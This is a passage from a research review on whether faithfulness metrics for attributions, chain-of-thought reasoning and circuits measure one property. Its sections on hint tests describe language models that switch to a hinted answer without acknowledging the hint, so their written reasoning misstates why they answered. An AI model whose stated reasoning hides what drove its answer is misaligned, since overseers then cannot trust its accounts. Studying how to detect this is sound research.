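Psychologists sometimes check a measure on groups they already know to differ. A depression questionnaire, for example, should give higher scores to patients in treatment for depression than to the general public. If it does, it has known-groups validity. To test faithfulness metrics this way, researchers can collect pairs of explanations in which one is more faithful for reasons that don't depend on any metric, and count how often each metric gives that one the better score. If all the metrics measure one property with reasonable accuracy, each should give the more faithful explanation the better score in most pairs.

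### Real explanations against random ones

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, turned this idea into a score called diagnosticity. For a metric F and two explanations u and v:

diagnosticity of F = P(F scores u as more faithful than v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Nobody knows exactly how faithful an explanation of an ordinary neural network is, so Chan and colleagues used pairs in which one explanation is very likely to be more faithful than the other. One explanation in each pair came from an established attribution method: LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input), word omission (which removes each word in turn and records the fall in the model's probability), or one of two methods that use the model's derivatives. The other gave every word a random number between 0 and 1. Chan and colleagues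 prove that if the random explanation is the more faithful one in a share ε of the pairs, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by at most ε.

They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets (two of film reviews and one of news articles) and two models (the transformer BERT and a smaller convolutional network). The table shows average diagnosticity over the three datasets.

| Metric | What it records | BERT | Convolutional network |
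|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | fall in probability without the top words | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | fall in probability with only the top words | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity | whether probability rises in step with importance as words return | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation | whether removing more important words lowers the probability more | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Decision flip, fraction of tokens | share of words to remove before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
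| Decision flip, most informative token | whether the decision changes without the top word | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last metric scores far below chance because of ties. Suppose that removing the top word changes the decision for 14% of real explanations and 5% of random ones, independently. The real explanation then scores better in 0.14 × 0.95 = 13.3% of pairs, the random one scores better in 0.05 × 0.86 = 4.3%, and the rest are ties. Diagnosticity counts ties as failures, so the metric gets only 13%, even though it favors the real explanation in about three-quarters of the pairs that aren't ties.

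The other five metrics do better than chance, but this is a weak test. A metric that counts how many of the top words express an opinion measures plausibility and doesn't use the model, yet it would probably pass the test on film reviews, because real attributions highlight such words more often than random numbers do.

The test's design also favours some metrics. About a sixth of the real explanations come from word omission, which ranks words by how much removing each one lowers the probability. Comprehensiveness also measures this drop, and at its 5% setting it removes just one token from the shorter film reviews, which average about 20 tokens. A random explanation can therefore never score higher than word omission on these reviews at that setting.

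Two metrics can also pass while measuring different things. Suppose explanations have two unrelated qualities, and random explanations score 0 on both while real ones score between 1 and 3 on each. A metric of each quality would have a diagnosticity of 100%, but the two metrics would agree on which of two real explanations ranks higher no more often than chance.

Chan and colleagues give a real example of such a conflict. For one short film review, sufficiency ranks word omission first and LIME last out of four attribution methods, and the fraction-of-tokens metric reverses those two positions. Yet both metrics score the methods' explanations above random ones on that dataset. Passing this test shows that a metric responds to large differences between explanations, but evaluators usually have to choose between methods that are all better than random.

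Diagnosticity also depends on how researchers compute the metrics. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) repeated the test on four datasets, including two that Chan and colleagues had used. Comprehensiveness averaged only 0.394 and sufficiency 0.349. Zhao and Aletras's formulas treat any rise in the model's probability as zero, which creates more ties and may account for part of the drop.

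The proposed "soft" versions of the metrics don't remove whole words. They randomly blank out parts of each word's internal representation, in amounts that depend on the word's importance. These versions scored 0.529 and 0.462. But random blanking also breaks ties, and a metric that assigned scores at random would get 0.5, so the increase is not good evidence that the soft versions are better at identifying faithful explanations.

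### Explanations of edited models

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) changes facts that a language model uses to create pairs of explanations that look equally sensible. Random text would be a poor comparison for explanations in words because it would not be a meaningful explanation. In one edited copy of the model, Rihanna is a researcher, and in another she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that she is a researcher is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. Both explanations are false about the real Rihanna, so a metric that measured plausibility would have little basis for distinguishing them.

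In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the false fact in the prompt and wrote the explanations to match. They used four tasks (checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and multi-step reasoning) and two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, so each metric has eight diagnosticity scores. CC-SHAP appears twice because it applies both to reasoning written before the answer and to explanations written after it.

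| Metric | What counts as a sign of faithfulness | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, before the answer | the same input words matter for the explanation and the answer | 0.318 | 0.561 | 0.939 |
| Paraphrasing | rewording the reasoning barely affects the answer | 0.509 | 0.554 | 0.609 |
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | as above | 0.345 | 0.549 | 0.898 |
| Adding mistakes | errors in the reasoning affect the answer | 0.405 | 0.508 | 0.599 |
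| Filler tokens | replacing the reasoning with dots affects the answer | 0.266 | 0.487 | 0.824 |
| Early answering | cutting the reasoning short affects the answer | 0.286 | 0.460 | 0.752 |
| Simulatability | the explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.077 |
| Counterfactual edits | the explanation mentions added words that change the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No metric scored significantly above chance (0.5) on every task with both models. Paraphrasing came closest, with eight scores above 0.5, five of them significantly. No metric was significantly above 0.5 on multi-step reasoning, but that task has only 200 examples, so a score has to reach about 0.57 to be clearly different from chance, compared with about 0.53 on the 1,000 counting questions.

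The scores near zero again come from ties. The counterfactual edits metric adds a random word to the question and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava wrote both explanations in advance, so neither is likely to mention the word, and the two nearly always tie. Ties also affected yes-or-no versions of the other metrics. On fact checking with Qwen, the filler tokens metric scored 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.824 when it recorded how much the answer's score changed.

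A metric that tracked nothing would score about 0.5, so a score far below that suggests the metric is tracking something. On fact checking, the filler tokens metric scored 0.824 with Qwen but 0.280 with Gemma, so with Gemma it usually rated the unfaithful explanation higher. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that some metrics partly measure the model's reaction to strange text, such as a sentence cut off in the middle.

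The results also depend on whether the edits worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the supposedly faithful explanation was easier for the edited model to predict than the other one. It nearly always was on fact checking, but less than half the time on analogies. CC-SHAP's best score, 0.939, was on analogies, so it is weak evidence in the metric's favour. Even a successful check does not prove that the model used the false fact to reach its answer, because an explanation that repeats a fact from the prompt will be easy to predict anyway.

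Zaman and Srivastava also repeated the test on Qwen with MEMIT, a technique that edits the model's parameters instead of its prompt. On fact checking, the metrics' scores under the two techniques correlate at 0.91, which they describe as strong agreement. But this correlation comes from simulatability and counterfactual edits, which score near zero under both techniques. Without those two metrics, it is −0.37. The two best results on the task both drop under MEMIT, early answering from 0.752 to 0.484 and filler tokens from 0.824 to 0.459. On analogies, the correlation is still 0.89 without simulatability and counterfactual edits.

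### A network with hand-set weights

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of failed edits by setting a network's weights by hand. Other researchers had trained networks on datasets designed with known relevant features, but a trained network may not use all of those features. Zhang and colleagues show this with two training images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. Their trained network classified both images correctly, and still did so when they showed it only the edge objects, but it did no better than guessing when they showed it only the central ones. An evaluator who assumed that the network used both objects would have marked a faithful explanation as wrong.

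Their main hand-built network identifies the most common of several preset colours in an image. It has a detector for each colour:

detector output = max(0, red match + green match + blue match − 2)

Each match is 1 if the pixel has exactly the right value and 0 otherwise, so the output is 1 only when all three match. Later layers count the pixels of each colour, and the network converts the counts into probabilities. Every pixel of a preset colour changes a count by the same amount, so Zhang and colleagues know which pixels the network uses.

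The study ranked attribution methods by how well their heatmaps matched the pixels that count towards the chosen colour, and compared this ranking with those from three perturbation metrics. It made this comparison for two versions of the network, one that ignores unfamiliar colours and one that responds to them unpredictably, as a trained network might when masking creates inputs unlike its training data.

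| Metric | Rank correlation with the known answer, unfamiliar colours ignored | Rank correlation, unpredictable response |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |

This is a harder test than beating random explanations, because the metrics must rank real attribution methods correctly. The unpredictable responses lower all three correlations, which supports the long-standing suspicion that masking artifacts distort these metrics. The figures are imprecise because the main analysis covers only seven attribution methods, some in several versions.

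Insertion reaches only 0.42 when the network ignores unfamiliar colours, so masking artifacts cannot explain that result. Insertion is probably testing a different claim. The network converts pixel counts directly into probabilities, so a lead of ten pixels gives a colour a probability above 99.9%. Any heatmap that ranks a few pixels of the right colour first will therefore get a nearly perfect insertion score, however it ranks the rest. Several methods' insertion curves do overlap.

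The known answer, by contrast, includes every pixel that counts. If the chosen colour has 300 pixels, a heatmap that highlights ten of them shows enough to produce the prediction but misses 290 relevant pixels. This heatmap would score well on insertion and badly against the known answer, and both scores would be correct because they measure different things. Researchers who build a network by hand know how it works, but they still have to choose what a faithful explanation of it should include. A metric may therefore fail the test because it is based on a different definition of faithfulness from the known answer.

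### Newer tests on written reasoning

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, tested metrics on chains of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. They designed tasks in which the output shows which intermediate steps the model must have computed, and used them to label 3,066 chains from ten models on 13 tasks. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful chain scores better than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, with ties counting as half. This avoids the problem that ties cause for diagnosticity. Most metrics were still close to the chance level of 0.5. The best reached 0.70 on whole chains, and a different metric was best on single steps, at 0.59.

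*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) examined a metric that removes one reasoning step at a time and treats a large effect on the answer as a sign of faithfulness. The metric's AUROC was 0.349 against human labels from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), so it usually ranked reasoning labeled unfaithful above reasoning labeled faithful. These labels do not establish whether the reasoning was faithful, however, because annotators cannot see the model's computation and may be judging plausibility.

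Angdembay and colleagues therefore made their own unfaithful examples. They took problems a model had answered wrongly, hinted at the right answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. For comparison, they used problems the model had solved without help. The metric again ranked the unfaithful examples as more faithful more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.389 for a Llama model and 0.251 for a Qwen model.

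They explain that the metric measures how strongly the answer depends on the written steps. A model that can solve a problem can often work out the answer with a step missing, so removing the step has little effect. They acknowledge that this makes the low scores on their own examples expected, since all the faithful examples came from problems the model could solve. Features a and b in the earlier four-feature model behave similarly, because the model can do without either one even though both support its output.

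The label "unfaithful" is also open to dispute in these cases. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) argues that failing to mention a hint does not by itself prove that reasoning is unfaithful. Reasoning might omit the hint and still contain steps that affected the answer.

Test results also depend on how researchers create the unfaithful examples. Angdembay and colleagues also told models to justify an answer they had been given, and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to detect this. The classifiers worked in all seven models tested. But in the two models where the team could compare them with human labels, the classifiers did not significantly detect the unfaithfulness that annotators had marked. Classifiers trained on the hint examples did so in some cases. The examples that were easiest to control were therefore the least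 like unfaithful reasoning that arises without such instructions.

### Ruling metrics out

Known-groups tests can rule out metrics that measure nothing, even if they cannot show that the remaining metrics measure the same property. How much a failure counts depends on the unfaithful explanations in the test. Random attributions are unfaithful under almost any specification, so failing to distinguish them from good ones, once ties are handled fairly, is strong evidence against a metric. When the known answer is more specific, a failure may mean only that the metric tests a different claim.

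*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models that an outside criterion had ranked by faithfulness. Every metric separated the models significantly, but one that measured necessity put them in the wrong order. That metric must be tracking some difference between the models, but it is unsuitable for choosing the more faithful one in that setting.

Testing whether faithfulness metrics measure the same property requires a different experiment. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trains a model to score better on one metric and then measures it on the others. If the metrics measure the same property, the other scores should improve too. If they don't improve, the metrics may still measure the same property, because training might have exploited a quirk of the chosen metric without making the reasoning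 more faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this framework, concludes that current metrics capture different notions of faithfulness.

To rule out metrics, Barr and colleagues used a test that avoids several of these problems. They matched a growing share of correct explanations to the wrong inputs. The shuffled explanations look just like the correct ones, so a metric can't pass by rewarding explanations that look realistic. Increasing the share gradually also tests whether a metric detects smaller differences than those between correct explanations and random numbers. PGI failed this test. Arguing that it measures a different specification of faithfulness is a poor defence, because there is no general reason to expect an explanation of one input to be accurate about another.

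## Whether faithfulness means the same for written reasoning and circuits

Most of the metrics so far score attributions or rationales, which point to parts of an input. Researchers also use the word "faithful" for the reasons that a language model writes down, and for circuits, which are sets of a model's internal components that supposedly carry out a task. These forms of explanation make different claims:

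| Form | Typical claim | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | these input features mattered, by these amounts | one output |
| Explanation written after the answer | these were the reasons for the answer | one output |
| Chain of thought, written before the answer | these steps led to the answer | one output |
| Circuit | these components are enough to do the task | many inputs |

Unlike a heatmap, a chain of thought is part of the process it describes. The model takes its own earlier words as input, so they can affect the answer. Whether the text is accurate is a separate question from whether the model relies on it. A model might work out a sum internally and then write down the correct steps without relying on them. It might also rely on inaccurate text as a kind of code, like the Trojan highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg described.

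### Tests of written explanations

In the hint test, an evaluator asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor suggests B. If the model switches to B and its reasoning doesn't acknowledge the hint, the reasoning counts as unfaithful.

The result depends on how the evaluator treats answers that don't change. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 20 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint on 5 of those. Its faithfulness rate is 85% if the evaluator counts unchanged answers as faithful, but 25% if the evaluator considers only the switched answers.

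Four tests from the last section (early answering, adding mistakes, filler tokens and paraphrasing) change the chain of thought instead of the question. After adding a mistake or paraphrasing the beginning, the evaluator has a model rewrite the rest of the reasoning and then asks for the answer again. A changed answer counts as a sign of faithfulness in the first three tests, but in paraphrasing an unchanged answer does.

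CC-SHAP, a measure from Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, needs no edits of this kind. It compares the input words that drive the answer with those that drive the explanation. The evaluator computes a Shapley value φⱼ for each input word j, once for the answer and once for every word of the explanation, and converts each set of values to shares:

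share of word j = φⱼ / (the sum of |φᵢ| over all input words)

The evaluator then averages the shares over the words of the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between these averages and the shares for the answer, so it runs from −1 to 1, and identical shares give 1. If three input words have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the explanation, CC-SHAP is 0.21/0.46, or about 0.46.

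### The self-consistency argument

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The older tests check only whether a model's outputs are consistent after an edit. A model could pass them even if different internal processes produced its answers and its explanations. A pass is also provisional, because the next edit might expose an inconsistency.

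This is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof. But the tests may still measure faithfulness indirectly, since an indicator can be evidence of a property without being a direct observation of it. The argument also relies on defining faithfulness by the model's internal processes. If a faithful explanation only has to represent the model's *behaviour*, as Shanklin and colleagues define it, it is natural to test faithfulness using the model's outputs.

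It is also doubtful that CC-SHAP measures a necessary condition. In one of Parcalabescu and Frank's examples, a model is asked which sentence is against common sense, "Lobsters live in the ocean" or "Lobsters live in the mountains". The answer might depend mainly on the word "mountains", while the explanation that lobsters are marine animals might depend mainly on "lobsters" and "ocean". The explanation could still be accurate, because a reason often involves things other than the words that prompted it.

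### Agreement between the tests

Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and seven older tests on 11 models (versions of LLaMA 2, Mistral and Falcon, plus the much weaker GPT-2). They used 100 examples from each of five tasks, including common sense, logical deduction and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On that last task, the share of the smallest LLaMA 2 model's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test.

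GPT-2's results show one cause of these differences. Its answers hardly ever changed, whatever the edit, so it scored about 100% on paraphrasing and hints, where an unchanged answer counts as faithful, and about 0% on the three tests that require a change.

The same effect is weaker in the other models. Parcalabescu and Frank did not correlate the older tests with one another, but the table does so using their published rates. It gives Spearman rank correlations across the ten models other than GPT-2. A positive number means that two tests tend to rank the same models as more faithful.

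| Tests compared | Average over five tasks | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering and adding mistakes | 0.87 | 0.81 to 0.93 |
| Adding mistakes and filler tokens | 0.74 | 0.24 to 0.92 |
| Early answering and filler tokens | 0.71 | 0.17 to 0.90 |
| Early answering and hints | −0.11 | −0.45 to 0.19 |
| Early answering and paraphrasing | −0.69 | −0.94 to −0.30 |
| Adding mistakes and paraphrasing | −0.70 | −0.95 to −0.48 |

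The tests that give higher scores when a model changes its answer correlate highly with one another, but the paraphrasing test ranks the models in nearly the opposite order. This is probably because some models change their answers easily, whatever the edit. If so, the high correlations mostly reflect a shared procedure and are poor evidence that the tests measure faithfulness.

Unstable answers are plausible here because the models chose their words partly at random. Reasoning also made some models much less accurate. On the two-option common-sense task, the larger LLaMA 2 chat model's accuracy fell from 94% when it answered directly to 48% after reasoning. An answer at chance level might change even if nobody edited the reasoning. Evaluators could check for this by regenerating answers without an edit and subtracting how often they change from the rate measured with edits. Ten related models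 are also a small sample, and more capable models may behave differently.

CC-SHAP agreed most often with counterfactual edits, the test that inserts words and checks whether the explanation mentions them. But their correlation across examples averages only 0.07 over the 55 combinations of model and task. Noise may partly explain the low correlation, because the older tests gave noticeably different results when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated them.

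### Several judges for the same reasoning

Even when the question, hint and reasoning are fixed, someone still has to decide whether the text acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much the method of deciding matters. He used three methods to classify 10,276 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models had switched to a hinted wrong answer. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second, which he calls the pipeline, used the same search and passed any case without a match to a panel of three language models. The third used a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

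The pattern search classified 74.4% of the cases as faithful, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%. The model rankings also depended on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the pipeline but seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings correlated at 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90).

Young concludes that chain-of-thought faithfulness is a family of related constructs. In his view, the pattern search measures whether the text mentions the hint, while Sonnet assesses whether the answer depended on it. He considers both readings defensible. In a typical disputed case, the model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The pattern search classifies this as faithful, but Sonnet does not.

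However, these cases are a poor example of two equally good constructs. Young selected them because the model had switched to the hinted answer, so text that presents the hint as incidental probably misdescribes what happened. Mentioning the hint looks more like a weak indicator of an accurate account than a separate kind of faithfulness. All three methods also use only the text, so none can directly detect whether the answer depended on the hint.

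The pattern of disagreement also allows a simpler explanation for some hints. When the hint was someone's opinion, the pipeline and Sonnet disagreed as follows:

| Hint | Both faithful | Only pipeline faithful | Only Sonnet faithful | Both unfaithful | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 0.06 |
| How the answer is graded | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 0.42 |

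The kappa of 0.06, which measures agreement corrected for chance, is close to the maximum possible here of about 0.064, because the pipeline passed 97% of the opinion cases and Sonnet passed only 54%. Nearly every case that failed under the pipeline also failed under Sonnet. Two examiners who ranked candidates in the same order but set different pass marks would produce the same pattern. The low kappa is therefore not evidence that the judges use different scales, though this doesn't prove that they share one.

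For the grading hints, by contrast, the judges' overall rates differ by only 2.9 percentage points, so Young treats the choice of judge as nearly irrelevant. But the judges disagreed on 543 of 2,829 cases (19%), and the overall rates are close only because those disagreements went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Young's data cannot show which verdicts are wrong without human labels or some other outside check.

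The best judge can also depend on the task. In *C2-Faith* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of three language models at detecting altered reasoning (94.7%), partly because it also flagged 29.6% of the unaltered chains, but it was the worst at finding the exact step that had changed.

Agreement is much higher when only the scoring formula varies. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) scored the same changes to chains of thought with three formulas, and every pair correlated at 0.67 or more. The two formulas that use the answer's probability or its logarithm had rank correlations of 0.92 to 1.00 with each other. Similarly, the image metrics agreed best when little more than the masking value changed.

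### What circuit faithfulness measures

To test a circuit, researchers usually leave its components intact and ablate the rest of the model, which means replacing each component's activity with zero, an average or its activity on another input. They then measure how much of the full model's performance remains:

circuit faithfulness = (circuit's score − fully ablated model's score) / (full model's score − fully ablated model's score)

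Researchers who study attributions and rationales would call this sufficiency. Circuit researchers often test separately whether a circuit is complete (leaves out no components that matter) and minimal (contains no unnecessary ones). Faithfulness therefore means something narrower for circuits than it does for Azzolin and colleagues, who require a faithful explanation to contain all and only the relevant parts.

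The score can also go above 1 if the circuit does the task better than the full model, or below 0 if it does worse than the fully ablated one, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out. A circuit that scores 1.2 does the task better than one that scores 0.9 but matches the full model less closely. The *MIB* (2025) benchmark therefore uses two metrics for circuit faithfulness, one that rewards performance and one that penalises distance from 1, each combined over many circuit sizes.

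The choice of ablation can also change the claim. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example from computer code. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so swapping a component's activity between them leaves the name in place. The paper notes that swapping therefore doesn't test the part of the circuit that copies the name, while replacing activity with an average does. It was also easier to score well with swapping. The paper's circuits, which were validated with averages, were not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a stricter test.

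The choice of ablation method does not always matter this much. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model had learned from examples to add one to every sum. All three methods of ablating the responsible attention heads (components that move information between words) made it return completely to ordinary addition. Because each method had the largest possible effect, their agreement is weak evidence that they would agree on components with smaller effects.

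### Convergence between rankings of components

Circuit researchers can test convergent validity more directly, because different methods assign importance to the same components. *F03 — Convergent Validity*, part of a proposed framework called Mechanistic Validity, describes such a test. Researchers rank a model's attention heads in three ways:

- **From the weights**, by analysing the model's parameters.
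- **By activation patching**, which replaces a head's activity with its activity on another input and records the effect.
- **By edge attribution patching**, which estimates the importance of the connections between components.

The proposal, which gives no results, then calls for computing a Spearman correlation between each pair of rankings, and kappa to measure whether the methods place the same heads in the circuit. It treats correlations above 0.8 as strong convergence and those below 0.5 as weak. It treats kappa above 0.6 as substantial agreement and below 0.4 as poor.

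Correcting for chance matters because most heads are outside any one circuit. Suppose a model has 144 heads and two methods each select 15, with 8 in common. They agree on 130 of the 144 heads, or 90%, but kappa is only 0.48.

Methods may agree because they share a bias, a possibility acknowledged in the proposal. Edge attribution patching was designed to approximate activation patching with less compute, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence than agreement between either one and an analysis of the weights. The design also needs a second trait to test discriminant validity, which researchers could get by ranking the same heads for an unrelated task. If a method's rankings for the two tasks are as similar as two methods' rankings for one task, the methods may just be finding heads that are active regardless of the task.

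Published data on whether faithfulness measures agree are limited. Li and colleagues found moderate agreement between ablation and gradient measures, but for concepts rather than circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews work on a well-studied task in which a model identifies which person in a sentence receives something. Different combinations of method and metric found different sets of attention heads, and none recovered the full known circuit. The paper also cites evidence that small changes in how researchers ablate components strongly affect faithfulness scores.

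Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that overlap between circuits can be an artifact of how ties are broken. They trained models to choose the next step of short logic proofs, and compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The ten top-ranked heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties, but much less when ties were broken at random. For example, a rule that always picks the lowest-numbered head would select the same heads in two models if those heads were tied with others in both. Sheng and Fu compared different models, but a test of whether rival importance measures converge on the same circuit in one model would have the same problem.

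A circuit's faithfulness score may also conflict with its performance on new examples. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) collected 1,680 circuits from four discovery methods on 14 tasks and compared circuits of equal size. In some comparisons, the circuit with the better faithfulness score behaved worse on held-out data, so a researcher selecting by that score would have rejected a better circuit that the method had already found.

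### A general construct or a shared word

One position is that faithfulness is a general construct that needs different indicators for each form, much as psychologists measure anxiety differently in children and adults. In its favour, the same kinds of claim recur across the forms:

| Claim | Rationale | Written explanation | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output depends on what the explanation names | mask the named features | insert mistakes into the reasoning | ablate the circuit |
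| What the explanation names is enough | keep only the named features | build a new input from the stated reasons | ablate everything else |

The other position is that the forms of explanation share the word "faithfulness" but relate to the model in different ways. The best evidence is in the cell about inserting mistakes. Editing a chain of thought tests whether the model uses its own text. Suppose the reasoning contains the sentence "The patient has a fever, so this is probably flu." If an evaluator changes the sentence and the answer changes, the model was using the sentence. But to test whether the diagnosis depended on the fever, the evaluator would have to change the patient's record. Masking a feature is this second kind of test, since it checks what a rationale claims.

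A defender of the general construct could reply that a chain of thought implies that its written steps led to the answer, which is reasonable if "steps" means the text, but not if it means reasoning inside the model that the text reports. The general construct therefore works best when the tests it covers all check the same specified claim. Hint tests and rationale metrics can both test whether an answer depended on part of the input, so they can reasonably be treated as indicators of one property. Early answering and filler token tests probably measure a different property, and using "faithfulness" for all of them hides that difference.

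### Evidence across forms

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing faithfulness across forms of explanation in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They had models answer questions both directly and after a chain of thought, and used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features active both times. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. A large fall counts as evidence that the chain of thought is faithful.

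On one model and one set of logic questions, this measure correlated at about 0.10 with tests that edit the text, 0.25 with a test that makes the model unlearn the knowledge in its reasoning steps, and 0.30 with a score based on circuits. The 0.30 is hard to interpret because a high circuit score means low faithfulness, and Wang and colleagues do not state whether they reversed the score before computing the correlation. If they didn't, the two measures tend to disagree about which reasoning is faithful.

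Wang and colleagues say they expected low correlations because the measures test different dimensions. However, noise would also produce low correlations, and they do not report how reliable the measures are. Their own measure is also limited because a probability cannot fall by more than its starting value. For one model, the average fall was 0.92 on easy science questions but 0.17 on mathematics problems, so the score may partly reflect how confident the model was in its direct answer.

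They also found that sharing features poorly predicts relying on them. Answers with above-median overlap had a 54% chance of an above-median fall, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. CC-SHAP may have the same problem, because it also measures the similarity between two processes.

Correlations like these cannot settle whether faithfulness is a single general property. Faithfulness belongs to an explanation, and two explanations of the same answer can differ in quality. A model's heatmap might be accurate and its written reasoning misleading, even if faithfulness means the same thing for both.

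A better test would express the same content as a rationale, a sentence and a circuit. Researchers could build a model whose answer is known to depend on both a hint and a fact in the question, each carried by known components. They would then prepare explanations in each form that name both causes, only the hint, only the fact, or something irrelevant. If faithfulness is a general construct, metrics that test the same claim should rank the four contents in the same order in every form. If it is only a shared name for different properties, the order should depend on the form.

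Each form of explanation would need at least two measuring procedures, as in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The test would also leave out claims that only one form can express. For example, a circuit can include the claim that the hint reaches the answer through a particular attention head, but a rationale that highlights words cannot.
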